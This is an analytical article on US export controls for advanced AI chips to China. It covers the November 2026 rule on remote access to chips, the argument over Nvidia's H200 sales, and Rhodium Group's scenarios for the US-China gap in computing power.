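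### The rule on rented computing

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop Chinese firms from renting abroad the advanced chips they can't freely buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad that will supply significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials will consider applications case by case. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

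According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rule sets the limit for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of about the same speed, nearly three times the limit. The rule counts data centers that work together as one system as a single data center, so a customer can't avoid it by spreading a training run across them.

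The license requirement depends on what the exporter knows about the chips' use. It also covers chips already abroad, so a data center's owner may need a license if it later starts serving Chinese customers. Data centers that were already serving them have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

The rule adds a general license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers of advanced chips to have them made at foreign factories. It formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including that rule's unenforced controls on exporting the weights of some AI models.

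Chinese companies already needed a license to buy the chips for their own sites abroad. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a legal analysis of earlier guidance, the requirement applies to any destination outside the United States. The January rule kept a presumption of refusal for these foreign sites, so a Chinese firm could have a better chance of getting an H200 for a site in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

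ChinaTechNews's objection that the rule controls hardware but not its rental is partly unfair, because a data center's owner can need a license when its customers change. But an American company that rents out chips inside the United States exports nothing, so the rule doesn't seem to cover it. In January the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the government license remote access directly. The Senate had not passed it by early December.

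China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures before the rule took effect, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported.

### Should American companies sell AI chips to China?

Nvidia's case for selling chips to China is that Chinese developers who build on its chips and software will stay dependent on them, while tighter controls would give Huawei the customers it needs to improve. Its chief executive told a Senate committee on December 3 that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, added that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

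Some Chinese evidence supports this. A Chinese government research institute says that moving a model between chip platforms is costly because each platform has its own closed software. Chen quotes industry analyst Ma Jihua as saying that customers' experience with domestic chips helps chipmakers improve them, and that sales of chips for running models could help pay for better training chips. Huawei would learn by producing chips, as Intel did with memory chips.

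Opponents argue that the sales help a rival catch up now, while the dependence they are supposed to create may never come. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that, at the same hearing, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted to block advanced chips from going to China. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. Nvidia's position is that the government sets the policy and the company complies with it.

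The dispute depends largely on whether demand or production capacity limits Huawei's sales. Suppose Chinese developers want 100 units of computing power. If Huawei can make all 100 and Nvidia sells 30, Huawei's sales drop to 70 and China's total stays the same, so Nvidia has slowed a rival without helping Chinese developers. But if Huawei can make only 10, it still sells all 10, and Nvidia's sale raises China's total from 10 to 40.

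The evidence points to a shortage of factories, at least for now. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says equipment controls are keeping Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from getting beyond 7-nanometer chips. It estimates that even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 4 million in 2027, their total computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. That forecast requires Nvidia's output to grow about twelvefold in two years, and by more if Huawei's chips improve. If Nvidia grows more slowly, the gap will be smaller but still large.

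Feith, of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Chinese companies can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The developer Zhipu said it had run its GLM-5.3-Flash model on 100,000 Chinese chips during a trial, though running a model is less demanding than training one.

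The Chinese government's goals also weaken the case for selling. Gallini's argument for licensing a possible competitor assumes that a firm with a comfortable business will stop looking for a substitute. In the earlier example, the licensed firm dropped its research, but it would have gone ahead if its government had valued success at just 0.022 more. China has pursued chip independence for years and has at times discouraged its firms from buying Nvidia's chips, so the extra value it places on success is probably far greater than 0.022.

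But tighter US controls reduce China's access to chips in the short term while giving it more reason to speed up development of its own, according to experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026).

Nvidia's interests also differ from those of the United States, as Choi and colleagues found for joint ventures. Nvidia earns the revenue from a sale, while American AI developers bear much of the harm if it helps their Chinese competitors. The government's 25 percent share of H200 revenue makes selling less profitable, but it doesn't compensate those developers, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales.

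### Rhodium's scenarios

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as half of a strategy to widen the gap in computing power with China. The other half is building more capacity in the United States and with its partners. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimated how that gap would change under two policies, measuring it as the computing power installed in the United States divided by all the computing power that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent.

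Rhodium considers two US policies, each with slow and fast growth in China's own chip production. Under the looser policy, the government makes deals with China and steers Chinese customers toward renting computing from large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, it enforces controls on rented computing and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

| | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
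|---|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict policy | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Under strict enforcement, Chinese firms would have about 8 percent as much computing power as the United States in 2027, compared with 14 percent under the looser policy. After that, China's own production matters more, and Chinese firms could have anywhere from 6 to 20 percent as much in 2030 under the strict policy.

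These figures allow a rough test of Nvidia's argument. If the argument is entirely right, and controls make Chinese chip production grow fast while sales keep it slow, the gap in computing power in 2030 is 5 times under either policy. If China's production grows at the same speed whatever the United States does, the strict policy leaves a wider gap. The looser policy therefore doesn't give the United States a larger lead by 2030 in either case.

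The two policies could produce the same gap in 2030 and still differ in an important way that Nvidia's supporters care about. Under the looser policy, Chinese firms would get more of their computing power from American companies, and Washington could threaten to cut it off. Under the strict policy, more of it would come from Chinese chips, which China could also sell to other countries.

Rhodium says the central question is whether AI that builds its own successors without human help would give the leader a decisive advantage or have more gradual effects. If the advantage could be decisive and come within a year or two, the gap in 2027 matters most, which favors strict controls. If progress is gradual, the years after 2030 and China's progress in making chips matter more.

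A lead in computing power also doesn't translate directly into better models. In an earlier Rhodium study, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judged the G7 countries and their partners dominant in chips and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. Chinese developers may have made better use of their chips, and distillation and published research may also have helped them.

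Rhodium thinks a mixture of the two policies is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. It also argues that neither policy can work unless the government first stops smuggling and unregulated renting. The bureau took a step toward this on November 23 by adding Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six other Southeast Asian organizations to the Entity List. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chips that Megaspeed bought ended up in China. Huang told the Senate committee he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.
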